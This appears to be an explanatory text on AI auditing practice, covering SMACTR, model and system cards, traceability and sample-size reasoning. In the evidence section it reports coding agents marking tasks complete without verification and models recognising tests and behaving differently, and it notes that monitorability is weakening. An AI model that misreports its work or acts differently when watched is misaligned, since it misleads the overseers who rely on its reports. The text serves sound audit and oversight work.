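The auditors enter each risk in an ethical risk chart, which rates it high, mid or low by combining likelihood and severity. They judge severity from the social impact assessment and the interviews, and likelihood from how often the failure occurred in adversarial tests. Those tests are a weak basis for estimating likelihood. If the auditors choose 50 difficult photographs and the booth misses the smile in 20 of them, they know the failure is real, but they can't conclude that 40 percent of customers will experience it. To estimate that share, they would need a sample of ordinary customers.

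Raji and colleagues give top priority to risks that are both likely and dangerous, but give no rule for severe but unlikely ones, such as the leaked photographs. The company should set a rule before testing. Otherwise, somebody under pressure to launch can rate such a risk "mid" and move on.

An audit of software that detects hip fractures on X-rays found a weakness that the software's good average score did not reveal. The software found 95.5 percent of fractures, against 94.5 percent for the best radiologist, and raised fewer false alarms than the doctors, according to University of Adelaide's *Algorithmic audit for safer medical AI systems* (2022). *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) describes how the auditor examined the errors individually. Many of them involved abnormal bones, for example from Paget's disease. The auditor then had every hip with abnormal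 bones or joints labelled, and found that the software was wrong in 50 percent of those cases, compared with 2.5 percent overall. The software had also missed an extremely obvious fracture.

Averages hide such failures because the groups are small. If a group makes up 1% of cases and the software gets half of them wrong, the group adds only half a percentage point to the overall error rate. Results for small groups are also uncertain, and if an auditor tests dozens of groups, some will look bad by chance. Liu and colleagues therefore treat a poor subgroup result as a possible problem to confirm on a larger sample.

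### Reflection, the remediation plan and the report

In the last stage, the auditors compare the test results with the principles from scoping and update the risk analysis. The two teams then write a remediation plan, which lists the problems in order of priority and what the engineers can do about them. The plan for the booth could include:

- retraining the model with more pictures of the groups that CelebA under-represents
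- treating a smile as a pose that people like in photographs, and not as a sign of emotion
- leaving the smile trigger off until the customer turns it on
- telling customers how the company stores pictures of their faces and asking for consent.

If the engineers do all this, Company X could approve the booth. The new default probably helps more than the retraining, because it also serves customers who do not want to smile. The auditors might have missed the new default if they had looked only at the model's accuracy. A useful plan would also include a person and a date for each item, and the test the auditors will repeat to confirm the fix.

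The documents go into a design history file, an idea Raji and colleagues borrow from medical device makers. The auditors condense the file into the audit summary report, which compares the results with the company's ethical objectives and technical requirements. For the booth, a reader should be able to trace the decision to turn the trigger off by default back to the test that prompted it, and then to the justice principle.

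### When the audit may end the project

The child-abuse tool goes through the same five stages, but in this case the company may decide not to build it. During scoping, the auditors already see that a poor model could contribute to a child's death or separate a family. During mapping, they describe the two kinds of error. A false positive takes up overstretched staff's time and may break up a family that could have recovered, while a false negative may leave a child in danger.

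Better engineering may not settle the matter, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the tool screens 10,000 families, and a child is in danger in 100 of them. At one setting, it finds 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 9,900 families, or 495. At a more sensitive setting, it finds 95 and wrongly flags 10 percent, or 990. The second setting finds five more children in danger but wrongly puts 495 more families under suspicion. Raji and colleagues say that nobody can choose between such errors without stating their values, and an auditor can at least insist that the company state them.

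During testing, the auditors would run a range of family profiles through the tool, varying details that correlate with race or income, to see whether the tool has learned to associate those details with abuse. The privacy risk is also higher because the records concern children. Raji and colleagues conclude that Company X might pause or cancel the project while it looks further into the ethics of the use and whether its team could carry out the remediation plan.

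They do not say which result would determine the decision. Cancelling the tool would also leave staff screening families by their own judgement and making their own errors, a drawback the audit file could easily omit. A fair audit would compare the tool's errors with theirs. Liu and colleagues make a similar point about medicine, where hospitals seldom monitor how accurate their doctors are at a particular task.

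### What later frameworks changed

Liu and colleagues adapted SMACTR for hospitals, where auditors often did not build the software and cannot change it. They therefore list separate tasks for developers and users. A developer can retrain the model, while a hospital can add human checks, exclude patients for whom the software is unreliable or stop using it. In the fracture audit, the auditors suggested excluding patients with deformed hips from the software's intended use if further monitoring confirmed the problem. Liu and colleagues warn that such exclusions can leave some groups with worse care.

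They also end the audit with a plan for the next one, since a hospital's patients and equipment change. They use the risk priority number only to rank risks against each other and as a baseline for later audits. In their view, it does not measure safety, and no particular value makes a risk acceptable. The fracture audit left out the detection score because staff could not easily have detected most of the failures, so the scores would have been nearly identical.

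For companies that build the most capable models, Gomez and colleagues extend auditing beyond a single product, with distinct audits of the model, the systems around it and the company's governance. For the photo booth, a model audit would check for missed smiles, a system audit would check who can open the stored photographs, and a governance audit would check whether managers can override a decision not to launch. They judge that findings about a model go out of date fastest, because people keep discovering new ways to get around its safeguards, whereas governance changes slowly. They offer arguments for this but no measurements. Their view is plausible, and it implies that a company cannot rely for long on one audit before launch.

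Outside auditors need a different starting point. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) sets out a procedure for external audits against fixed criteria and uses it for New York City's bias-audit law. SMACTR also depends on cooperation from engineers, as *A Code-Level Audit of X* notes. That study had only part of the company's code, so it could only record the points where it could go no further, whereas an internal auditor would have interviewed someone or asked for the missing document.

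*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) extends the failure analysis to AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, and to groups of agents. The extended version links each failure to causes, warning signs and controls, and adds faults in planning and in communication between agents. But a team that works upwards from individual faults can still miss harm that arises when every part works as intended, a weakness that *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* also identifies. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* describes an alternative, system theoretic process analysis, which starts from the losses the people involved want to avoid. With the booth, a team might start from "a customer cannot get a picture" and work back to the missing shutter button, even if the smile detector had no fault.

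### What SMACTR leaves open

Raji and colleagues wrote SMACTR for companies that have already decided to audit a system, and they leave the choice of system to the company. That choice matters because the photo booth looked harmless until the audit began, and a company that audits only products with obvious dangers would have skipped it. A short scoping exercise for every product would catch more such cases, but it would also take time that the auditors could spend on the child-abuse screening tool.

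The framework also gives no threshold for acceptable performance. If the booth recognises 96 percent of smiles in one group and 91 percent in another, auditors can use SMACTR to find and report the gap, but not to decide whether five points is too many. Raji and colleagues acknowledge the problem and hope that ethics can develop something like the tolerable-risk limits of safety engineering. Liu and colleagues suggest "hard stop" thresholds, where a hospital sets a minimum performance level in advance and immediately withdraws the software if it falls below that level. The hospital still has to choose the number, as companies do when they set targets under *capAI*. In medicine, estimates of doctors' error rates offer a point of comparison, but no comparable figure exists for a smile-triggered camera.

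Finally, SMACTR does not specify who can stop a launch. Its diagram, which Liu and colleagues reproduce, places the "go–no-go" decision after the audit. Raji and colleagues tell auditors to identify the people who can act on the results, and they expect leadership to review the remediation plan. But they give the auditors no veto, so a manager could accept every finding and release the product anyway. A veto would create another problem, because the auditors would later have to audit launches they had allowed. A company can instead name the decision-maker during scoping, choose someone who is not responsible for meeting the launch date, and require written reasons whenever that person releases a product against the auditors' advice.

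## The documents an auditor expects to find

An auditor who follows an AI system from the first request to its failures in use can expect to find about ten kinds of document. Companies name and combine them differently, and a small team may keep several in one file. The table gives typical authors and dates, using the CV-screening tool as an example.

| Document | Usual author | When | Question it helps the auditor answer |
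|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements and intended use | Product manager | Before development | What should the tool do, and for whom? |
| Datasheet | The people who collect and clean the data | During that work | Where do the training and test data come from? |
| Experiment and change records | Engineers and their software | At every training run, test and change | What did the team try, and what did it change afterwards? |
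| Model card | Model developers | When a version is ready | How well does the model work, and for which groups? |
| System card | Product team, with safety or legal staff | Before release | How do the model, its safeguards and its users work together? |
| Risk register | Product team, with a named owner for each risk | From the first design onwards | What could go wrong, and who is dealing with it? |
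| Deployment approval | A manager with authority to refuse | Just before release | Who accepted the remaining risks, and on what grounds? |
| Operating logs | The running software | At every use | What did the tool do in this case? |
| Incident reports | The staff who handle the failure | Within days of it | What went wrong, and did the company fix it? |
| Algorithmic design history file | One named person on the product team | Throughout | Can an outsider reconstruct the main decisions? |

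### Before and during development

The requirements document lists what the tool must do, and the statement of intended use limits who may use it and for what. For the CV tool, the statement might read "ranks applications for warehouse jobs, written in English or German, for recruiters who reread a sample of the rejections". An auditor who compares that sentence with the customer contracts might discover that the sales team also sold the tool for choosing managers, a use that nobody tested. A vague purpose such as "supports hiring decisions" would cover both uses, so the comparison would not reveal the problem. Raji and colleagues also want developers to record foreseeable misuse, because researchers have found large gaps between intended and actual uses of algorithms in criminal justice and online journalism.

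Datasheets take their name from the electronics industry, where a datasheet lists a component's operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. A datasheet for a dataset records how the data were collected, whether anyone reviewed the ethics of the collection and whether the data concern people. For the CV tool, it would record which years the old applications come from, which managers made the hiring decisions and which applications the engineers removed. If the team writes the datasheet before removing applications and never updates it, it won't accurately describe the data used to train the model.

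Developers now often train models on text that other models wrote, or on other models' judgements of which answers are good. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that developers rarely disclose this in any standard way, which leaves another, newer gap in the documentation. A company that builds its CV tool on such a model cannot tell whose preferences the tool has inherited.

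Experiment records should give the code version, data version, settings and results of each training run and test, and change records should explain what changed afterwards and why. Teams are often tempted to keep the scores and delete the outputs behind them. Ozturk and Aydiner (2026) report in *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* that their own organisation compared a model with 252 million parameters to one with 642 million. The scoring program counted 8.0 percent of the smaller model's answers as correct and 8.8 percent of the larger one's. The program later turned out to accept false matches, and nobody could rescore the answers because the organisation no longer had them.

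Failed runs belong in the record too. If engineers tried 20 versions of the CV tool and only one met the three-point rule on pass rates, the auditor needs to know about the other 19, because that one may have passed by luck.

### Model cards and system cards

*Knowledge Cards* (2026) traces model cards to a 2019 proposal by Mitchell and colleagues. A good card gives test results for separate groups of people and explains how the developers built the model and what they assumed. People inside the company read it too, since the engineers who put a model into a product often didn't train it.

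The most common weakness is a limitation too general to check. Chae and colleagues give the example of a warning that a model "may generate harmful content", without describing the test, the failures observed, or the conditions that make them more likely. The equivalent for the CV tool would be "may reflect bias in historical data". A useful card would state that the tool's pass rate was 2.4 percentage points lower for women than for men on a named set of 6,000 applications, and that nobody tested it on applicants over 60.

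A system card covers the whole product. For the CV tool, this includes the cut-off score, the screen that recruiters see, and the weekly rereading of rejected CVs, none of which is part of the model. According to *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports*, the card should separate conclusions from direct tests, conclusions from design assumptions, and open questions. "Recruiters will notice obvious mistakes" is a design assumption until somebody tests it, and listing it beside the test results makes it look better supported than it is.

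When a card relies on an evaluation, readers also need to know how the evaluation was conducted. *Audit Cards* (2025), which draws on 25 earlier works, recommends reporting six kinds of information: who the auditors were, what they covered, their methods, what they had access to, how they protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the work. The proposal lets developers add these details to an existing system card instead of creating another document.

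### From the risk register to the incident report

A risk register is a running list of what could go wrong. Raji and colleagues describe internal auditors who build one with product teams by asking what could go wrong at each step of a process. The failure analysis supplies many of the entries. Each entry should name the control that limits the risk, a person responsible and the date of the last review. An entry such as "bias: medium, mitigated" has none of these, and it could stay unchanged for years while the tool changes.

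The deployment approval is often the shortest document and one of the most important. It should identify the exact version approved, the test results the manager relied on, the remaining risks and any conditions. A manager might approve the CV tool "provided recruiters reread 50 rejections a week". The auditor checks whether anybody passed that condition on to the recruiters. An approval dated after the launch, or one that names the product without a version, is weak evidence that anyone made a decision about the software now in use.

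Operating logs record individual cases. For each application, the CV tool's log should hold the time, the tool's version, the score, the cut-off and what the recruiter did next. Engineers usually design logs to find crashes, so a log may show the server's response time but not which version of the model produced the score. Complete logs also hold applicants' personal data, so the company has to decide how long to keep the logs and who may read them.

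The log for a language model needs to include each answer, because an auditor who repeats the prompt may not get the same answer, even with random word choice switched off. Ozturk and Aydiner cite an experiment in which running one prompt 1,000 times with that setting gave 80 different outputs, although a change to the underlying software made all 1,000 identical. They also want the log to mark missing measurements as missing and give the reason. If the CV tool fails to read a file and the log records a score of zero, an auditor would mistake a technical fault for a very weak applicant.

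An incident report should cover what happened, when staff noticed, which version was running, who was affected, the cause and the correction. Medical device makers have to update their risk analysis as they discover new risks, and Raji and colleagues present this as a model for AI. In a company that doesn't do this, the support desk can respond to a customer's complaint that the hiring tool rejects everyone with a foreign diploma by reading the applicant's CV by hand and closing the case. That applicant gets a fair reading, but nobody updates the risk register and the tool keeps rejecting other applicants with foreign diplomas.

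### The design history file

Raji and colleagues modeled their "algorithmic design history file" on the design history file used for medical devices. The algorithmic file should point to the documents showing that the team followed the company's values and that the system's benefits outweigh its risks.

Clear links between documents matter more than a complete collection. A shared folder of 400 files may contain everything and still be useless to an auditor who wants to know why the cut-off score is 62. A short index works better if it connects each requirement to the risk behind it, the test that checked it and the approval that relied on the test. If a team assembles the file in the week before an audit, as teams are often tempted to do, it has to guess at some of the links, and the guesses will tend to make the project look more orderly than it was.

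### Tracing one claim

Suppose the company tells a customer that it tested the CV tool "on the version we shipped". To check this, the auditor works back from the software running now. The table shows what the auditor might find. A fingerprint here is a hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents that in practice changes whenever the file does.

| Link in the chain | What the auditor finds | Does it match? |
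|---|---|---|
| Running model | Version 4.2, fingerprint 9F3A, in use since 14 May | Starting point |
| Approval | 12 May, "version 4.2", signed by the head of recruitment | In name only, as it gives no fingerprint |
| Test run | 6 May, version 4.2, fingerprint 71C0, gap of 2.4 points | No |
| Test data | "Old CVs (latest)" | Nobody can tell |
| Change record | 9 May, retrained to read foreign diplomas | Explains the mismatch |

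An engineer retrained the model three days after the test and kept the version number. The claim is false, although the people who made it may believe it. The retraining may have done no harm, but the 2.4-point gap was measured on the old model, so it is no longer evidence about the tool applicants face. The company has to repeat the test on model 9F3A with a dataset it can identify, and the head of recruitment has to approve the tool again.

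The record needs an identifier for every part of the system that can change a result, because a matching fingerprint would show only that the model is the same. The cut-off score, for example, is in a settings file, and raising it changes who gets through without changing the model. In a product built on a language model, the "version" also includes the company's standing instructions to the model, the content filters and any tools the model can use. A supplier may also update a rented model without changing its name.

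Public records suggest that model names are often inconsistent and test settings are often missing. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, gathered about 102,000 published test results for 5,816 models. The same model could appear as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" or "OpenAI GPT-4", so they had to match names before comparing results. In 96.5 percent of cases, the report lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, such as the limit on answer length. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported a result, the developers had supplied 0.0 percent of these details and the outside parties 16.6 percent.

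Those details can change the result. In 51.9 percent of cases where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their results differed by more than Reuel and colleagues' 5 percent threshold. But 98.2 percent of the pairs of model and test had results from only one party, so readers have nothing to compare them with. Companies may keep better records internally, so an auditor should ask for those before concluding that a test has no traceable basis.

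Dataset information is also often missing. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) examined 97,940 models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, and found dataset information for 39 percent and a link to a version-controlled code repository for 59 percent. Even when the dataset is named, its name does not establish whether the model was trained on the test questions, which would inflate its score.

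### How complete published documents are

Most measurements of completeness cover public documents, because researchers can get them. According to *MetaGAI* (2026), a large 2024 study of Hugging Face model cards by Liang and colleagues found that quality varied substantially and that developers often left the evaluation and limitation sections empty or incomplete. *AdaQE-CG* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a newer collection, where safety, ethics and performance figures contribute almost nothing to the completeness of model cards. The dataset cards in that collection are considerably fuller, mainly because they cover technical matters well, but they also contain little about privacy and limitations.

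Two other studies from 2026 appear to contradict each other. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face as of January. They found a model card for 498 of them and safety content for 376, or 75.2 percent. Erfan and colleagues examined every model with more than 100 downloads and found a safety-risk assessment for only 9.8 percent.

Much of the difference probably comes from how the two studies counted. Chae and colleagues searched the cards for safety-related keywords, so a card could count even if it mentioned bias only to state that nobody had tested for it. Erfan and colleagues used a program that sorts a model's public information into fixed fields, which can miss a risk that the developer discussed under an unusual heading. The program found no statement of intended use in any of the 97,940 cases, which is hard to believe, and Erfan and colleagues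 acknowledge that its limits may affect which fields appear. So 75.2 percent probably overstates how common useful safety information is, and 9.8 percent may understate it.

Their overall average of 54 points out of 100 also needs care, because every model received the full 20 points for required fields, such as the record's format and serial number, that don't describe how the model was built or tested. On the model-card fields alone, the average was 19.5 percent. Technical limitations were documented for 49 percent of models with a linked research paper and a declared dataset, compared with 7 percent of models with neither.

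Among the 500 models that Chae and colleagues studied, downloads explained less than 1 percent of the variation in how much governance language the model cards contained. The developer's identity mattered far more, with Meta and Google using more safety terms than Alibaba's Qwen team. A company choosing a model for its CV tool therefore cannot assume that a popular model has a proper card.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on what they disclose about their main model, the data and computing power behind it, and its use after release. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Two people scored each indicator separately and agreed 89.4 percent of the time, and the companies could then respond. The average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and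 Midjourney scored 14 each. The companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, how people use the models and the effects of that use. They averaged 9.2 points out of 34 for disclosing the resources used in development. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests.

The average had been 58 in 2024, and Stanford HAI, a university institute, titled its summary of the results *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*. The 2024 and 2025 averages are not directly comparable, because Wan and colleagues introduced 55 new indicators, kept only nine unchanged and made several stricter. Only seven companies submitted their own reports, down from 14, and companies that do so tend to score higher. Individual cases are better evidence of decline. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training computation, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not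 in 2025. The index also measures what companies publish, so a company with excellent internal files could still score 14. The models it covers date from May 2025 or earlier.

System cards for the most capable models have grown much longer since then. Workroom Productions (2026), a software-testing site, counts six pages of assessment in Anthropic's June 2024 card for Claude 3.5 and more than 200 pages in its April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a project that compares 28 models from nine companies, lists GPT-6 Astra at 28,000 words. A longer card helps an auditor only if it contains the decisive evidence. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted key parts of its risk report on Mythos Preview and that outsiders still could not reproduce the safety results, even though the company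 disclosed more than most. Developers can have good reasons to withhold details of dangerous capabilities, but an internal auditor should be able to read the full version and can at least confirm that the public text represents it fairly.

### When documentation becomes form-filling

Critics of documentation requirements argue that people under pressure will fill in any form with whatever gets it accepted. The Hugging Face data support them. Erfan and colleagues found a description for 99.99 percent of the models, but only 211 descriptions, or 0.22 percent, contained more than placeholder text. Some of the placeholders may come from the program rather than the developers. Either way, an auditor who checked only that the description field was filled in would have passed nearly every model. In the forum post *A Sketched Proposal for Interrogatory, Low-Friction Model Cards*, someone with an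 auditing background complains of selective disclosure, flattering metrics and generic limitations. Forms also take time that engineers could spend on testing.

One remedy, which Raji and colleagues recommend for checklists, is to ask open questions. A company can easily answer yes to "Have you tested for bias?", but somebody must have looked at the results to answer "Which group had the lowest pass rate, on which dataset, and what did you do about it?" An auditor can also prove a specific answer wrong. Wan and colleagues made a similar change to the transparency index. Earlier editions gave a point for any clear description of what a model could do, even one as broad as "text generation", while the new one requires developers to name the capabilities they specifically trained for. Open questions take longer to answer and the answers are harder to compare across products, so a company might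 keep tick-boxes for simple facts and save open questions for matters of judgement.

A second remedy is to write during development. An engineer who explains the cut-off score on the day of the decision still remembers the alternatives and does not yet know whether the choice will look good. But teams discard most early versions, so writing a full model card for each would waste a lot of work. It is more sensible to write a few sentences at each real decision and let software record the rest.

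*Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that runs alongside the training program. It calculates fingerprints of the data and the finished model, lists the software involved and compares test results with thresholds the company set beforehand. In a trial on a credit-scoring model with 1,000 past loan cases, the ratio between age groups was 0.286, below the threshold of 0.50, so the tool recorded a failure and opened an item for somebody to fix. The tool can also link a failed test to the planned remedy, the risk, the company's objective and the policy behind it, so an auditor doesn't have to reconstruct those links by hand. The lead author works for the company that makes the tool, and a demonstration on a small public dataset cannot show how well it would work in a large organisation.

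The same example shows why a person still has to review automatic records. The tool passed the model on sex with a ratio of 0.818, just above the threshold of 0.80. The paper also gives rates of 35.16 percent for women and 27.68 percent for men, a ratio of 0.787, which would fail. The two figures may come from different parts of the data, and an auditor would have to check this before accepting the pass. The auditor should also ask why the threshold was 0.80 for sex but only 0.50 for age. The tool's format has a field for this justification, but a person has to fill it in.

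Some researchers now use language models to write model cards, as in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026). This could save engineers time when the facts already exist in test records and code. But it also makes it easier to produce a fluent limitations section for a model whose limits nobody has tested, so each statement in a generated card should link to its source record.

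## What counts as sufficient evidence

How much evidence an auditor needs depends on the exact claim the auditor wants to make, so even a complete set of documents may not be enough. For example, a signed policy on rereading rejected CVs is good evidence that the company has the policy, but poor evidence that recruiters follow it.

### On paper, by design and in practice

Auditors ask whether a control is documented, whether it is well designed and whether it worked throughout the period under review. Design effectiveness means the control would keep the risk within limits if people carried it out as described. Operating effectiveness means people carried it out as described and it had the intended result.

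Suppose the CV-screening tool rejects 2,000 applicants a week, 1 percent of them wrongly, and the policy tells recruiters to reread 50 randomly chosen rejected CVs each week. The policy's design is weaker than it looks. In about six weeks out of ten, the sample will contain none of the 20 wrongly rejected applicants, however carefully the recruiters read. Over twelve weeks, they can expect to find about six out of 240. The rereading might reveal that the tool has suddenly become much worse, but it helps few of the wrongly rejected applicants. An auditor can work this out without the logs, then use them to check whether recruiters did the rereading at all.

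Equifax, a US credit-reporting company, had risk registers and incident-handling policies before its 2017 data breach, but it had not fixed known software weaknesses, which attackers exploited. Gomez and colleagues cite the case to show that auditors need evidence about the technical systems as well as governance documents.

A record that a task is complete can be just as weak. *Soei* (Khan and K S, 2026) studied 45 real working sessions of AI agents that write software. The agents marked 322 to-do items as complete after editing code, 186 of them (57.8 percent) without any verification between the edit and the mark. The code for those 186 items may have been correct, but marking them complete is not evidence that it was.

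### Matching documents with tests

Gomez and colleagues pair documents from each stage of an AI system's life with tests of whether the documents reflect what happened. The table gives six of their pairs, and the last column adds the questions a good result would leave unanswered.

| Document | Test | Still open after a good result |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Find a documented case where it stopped or changed a development or release decision | Whether it would hold under more commercial pressure |
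| Board and risk committee minutes | Check whether any release went ahead despite unresolved safety concerns | Concerns that nobody raised or wrote down |
| Statement of acceptable risk | Compare actual release decisions with the stated limits | Whether the limits are sensible |
| Model weights | Compare the cryptographic fingerprint of the evaluated model with that of the deployed one | The settings, filters and tools around the model |
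| Data-filtering logs | Confirm that the filters removed known kinds of harmful content | Kinds that nobody knew to look for |
| Reports of adversarial testing | Check that fixes address the cause and not only the prompts that worked | Attacks that nobody tried |

The fingerprint comparison takes minutes and its result is clear. The test of the safety framework is harder to interpret. If the auditor finds no case where the framework changed a decision, perhaps no model has come near the framework's limits, or perhaps managers always find a reason why the limits do not apply. The auditor could look at the releases that came closest to the limits and read how people argued for them. For the CV tool, the auditor could start with a version that had a gap of 2.9 percentage points, because someone may have rerun the test until it passed.

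### Reasonable and limited assurance

For reasonable assurance, an auditor collects enough suitable evidence to make a wrong conclusion unlikely, then states the conclusion positively, as in "the company reread rejected CVs every week". For limited assurance, the auditor does less work or sees less evidence, and usually states the result negatively, as in "we found nothing to suggest that the company skipped a week". An auditor who had read only three weeks of logs could honestly write only the negative statement. Neither level corresponds to a fixed percentage of certainty.

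Limited access also reduces the assurance an auditor can give. Gomez and colleagues write that auditors who see only policies and procedures can judge a control's design but not whether it works in practice. Where a company withholds technical information, they want the auditor to offer only limited assurance and explain how the missing evidence affects the conclusion. METR, an organisation that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, reviewed OpenAI's method for testing whether someone could retrain the model gpt-oss-120b to reach dangerous levels of ability. METR worked from documentation alone, so it could recommend improvements to the method but could not confirm the results.

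Some claims are too vague for either level. According to Zhao's *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026), an auditable claim specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. "Our agent is safe" specifies none of these, so it fails before an auditor reads any records. Zhao allows three verdicts: supported, contradicted and undecidable. An auditor who lacks a record can choose "undecidable" instead of passing the company or accusing it of a violation. Zhao also wants the auditor to name the missing record, so the company knows what to keep next time.

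### How many checks support a claim

Suppose a system fails in a share *p* of cases. One randomly chosen case goes well with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent cases all go well with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. If this is 0.05 or less, a system with a failure rate of *p* or higher would produce *n* clean checks at most one time in 20. An auditor who finds no failure in *n* checks can then state with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below *p*. Solving for *n* gives

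*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*).

For *p* = 1 percent, the right-hand side is 298.07, so the auditor needs 299 checks. A handy approximation is 3 divided by *p*.

| Failure rate to rule out | Checks needed with no failures | Checks needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The auditor has to choose the number of checks and the number of failures allowed in advance. Someone who plans 59 checks, finds a failure and then extends the test to 93 has given the system a second chance to pass, so the confidence is lower than 95 percent. The 95 percent is how often the method would catch a bad system, not the probability that this system is good enough, which would also depend on what the auditor knew beforehand.

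A failure rate of 0.1 percent still means 1,000 failures in a million applications, and ruling out a failure rate of one in a million would take about three million checks with no failures. For rare but catastrophic failures, an auditor therefore needs other evidence, such as whether access restrictions and shutdown procedures work.

The same calculation applies to controls. If recruiters did the rereading in all twelve weeks of a quarter, the auditor knows the company followed the rule that quarter. But twelve clean weeks rule out only the possibility that the company skips the rereading in about 22 percent or more of weeks in general.

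### Why test prompts seldom fit the calculation

The calculation assumes that the checks are a random sample of the cases the claim covers, that they are independent, and that the checker notices every failure. Test prompts for a language model rarely meet any of these conditions.

Test prompts, whether written for the test or taken from a public benchmark, cover only problems somebody thought of. Results can also vary a lot with the source of the examples. Zhao reports that a set of rules for identifying AI agents with more access than their tasks required had an F1 score of 0.65 on examples from six sources, but the score ranged from 0.41 to 0.96 across the sources. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both misses and false alarms. A company whose agents resemble those in the worst source would learn little from the overall score. Attackers also don't choose prompts at random. If one prompt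 in 10,000 gets past a safeguard, an attacker who finds it can use it every time.

Prompts are not independent when they are variants of each other. Suppose a company tests 300 prompts, made by inserting ten names into each of 30 templates. If the model treats all ten versions alike, the company has made only 30 checks, enough to rule out a failure rate of about 10 percent but not 1 percent. The problem also affects careful research. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, analysed 277 test runs that each replayed 24 recorded sessions from a pool of 72, so the same sessions kept recurring. Theodoro acknowledges that the confidence limits still treat the runs as independent.

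An auditor also needs more clean checks if the grading program misses failures. If it detects only half of them, the auditor needs 598 clean checks to rule out a 1 percent failure rate. Companies can come closer to meeting the assumptions by drawing cases at random from real use, counting templates instead of prompts, and having people regrade a sample of the answers.

### Models that recognise tests

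If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, even 2,995 clean checks reveal little about what it does when it believes the situation is real, and running more does not help. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists the ability to recognise tests, known as evaluation awareness, among the limitations of testing a finished model shortly before release.

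Monitoring the model in real use, the obvious alternative, is also getting harder. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, based on the institute's pre-release testing. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. An auditor should therefore state that a test result covers behaviour under test, and give more weight to controls that work whether or not the model believes it is being tested. For instance, an agent without a password for the payroll system cannot log in with one.

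### When evidence expires

Test results describe one version of a system, used in one way, on one kind of input. They may no longer apply after a company retrains a CV-screening tool or sells it for a new use, such as choosing managers. The inputs can also change even if the company does nothing, for example when applicants start writing their CVs with a chatbot.

Evidence can also become outdated because attackers improve. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Anthropic, which reported in August 2025 that people were still closely directing the cyberattacks that used its model. By November it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did most of the work. A safeguard judged adequate in August would have needed reassessing in November, even if neither it nor the model had changed.

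It is better to list the events that invalidate a result, such as retraining, a new group of users or a newly discovered attack, than to rely only on a fixed expiry date, which leaves the result valid until that date even if one of these events happens sooner. Results should still have a maximum age, to cover changes that nobody notices.

### Reusing old results

Companies reuse old test results because repeating every test after every change is expensive. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla (2026), in *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*, define when a stored result is still valid for a new release:

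1. Someone with authority to sign the result did so, and the signature is genuine.
2. The rules for the check, including its inputs and who may sign, are unchanged.
3. The intended use, setting and risk level are the same.
4. Every input on the check's list has the same fingerprint as before.
5. The result has not passed its maximum age.
6. The system passed the check.

They built a program that applies these conditions and tested it on nine faults and manipulations, including an edited record and a passing result signed by the model's own developers. The program blocked eight. A simpler program that mainly verified signatures blocked three. Neither blocked the case in which a definition behind the fairness test had changed but was missing from the list of inputs.

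Data Version Control is software that divides a project into stages, such as data preparation, training and evaluation, and repeats a stage only if something on its list of inputs has changed. To find out how often these lists are incomplete, Mukhopadhyay and Nalla replayed 38,083 saved changes from 714 public projects that use the software. Skipping stages whose listed inputs had not changed avoided 83.4 percent of the stage runs. But in 3.3 percent of the saved changes, the software reused at least one result even though the code or settings behind it had changed. This happened at least once in 31 percent of the projects. Reused results were out of date most often in evaluation stages, which produce the evidence auditors rely on. The rate there was 4.9 percent, compared with 2.0 percent for data preparation.

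Many of the out-of-date results were probably harmless. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla examined 40 cases by hand and confirmed a missing input in 36, but only 14 of the changes plausibly altered the result. That would put consequential errors at about 1.2 percent of saved changes. These figures exclude changes to the surrounding software, such as a new version of a library. Including them raises the 3.3 percent to 13.2 percent, though nobody knows how many of them matter. Public projects are also not representative of companies' internal ones.

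One of the projects is the software that the Cook County Assessor's Office in Illinois uses to produce its initial estimates of home values. In January 2024, a one-line correction changed how the evaluation stage calculates statistics on how evenly the office assesses homes. The corrected script was not on the stage's list of inputs, so the standard command would have kept the old statistics. The replay found reuse of out-of-date results in 83 of the 264 saved changes before the office completed its input lists that August, and in none of the 141 afterwards. The replay does not show whether the office ever relied on an old figure.

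When Mukhopadhyay and Nalla had software automatically add each stage's imported code files to its inputs, out-of-date reuse fell from 3.3 to 0.4 percent of changes, and the projects still avoided 81.6 percent of stage runs. Repeating a random tenth of the reused checks works less well. If a missing input affects a check in every release, the probability that the check is never repeated in *n* releases is 0.9^*n*, so it takes 29 releases to have a 95 percent chance of repeating it at least once.

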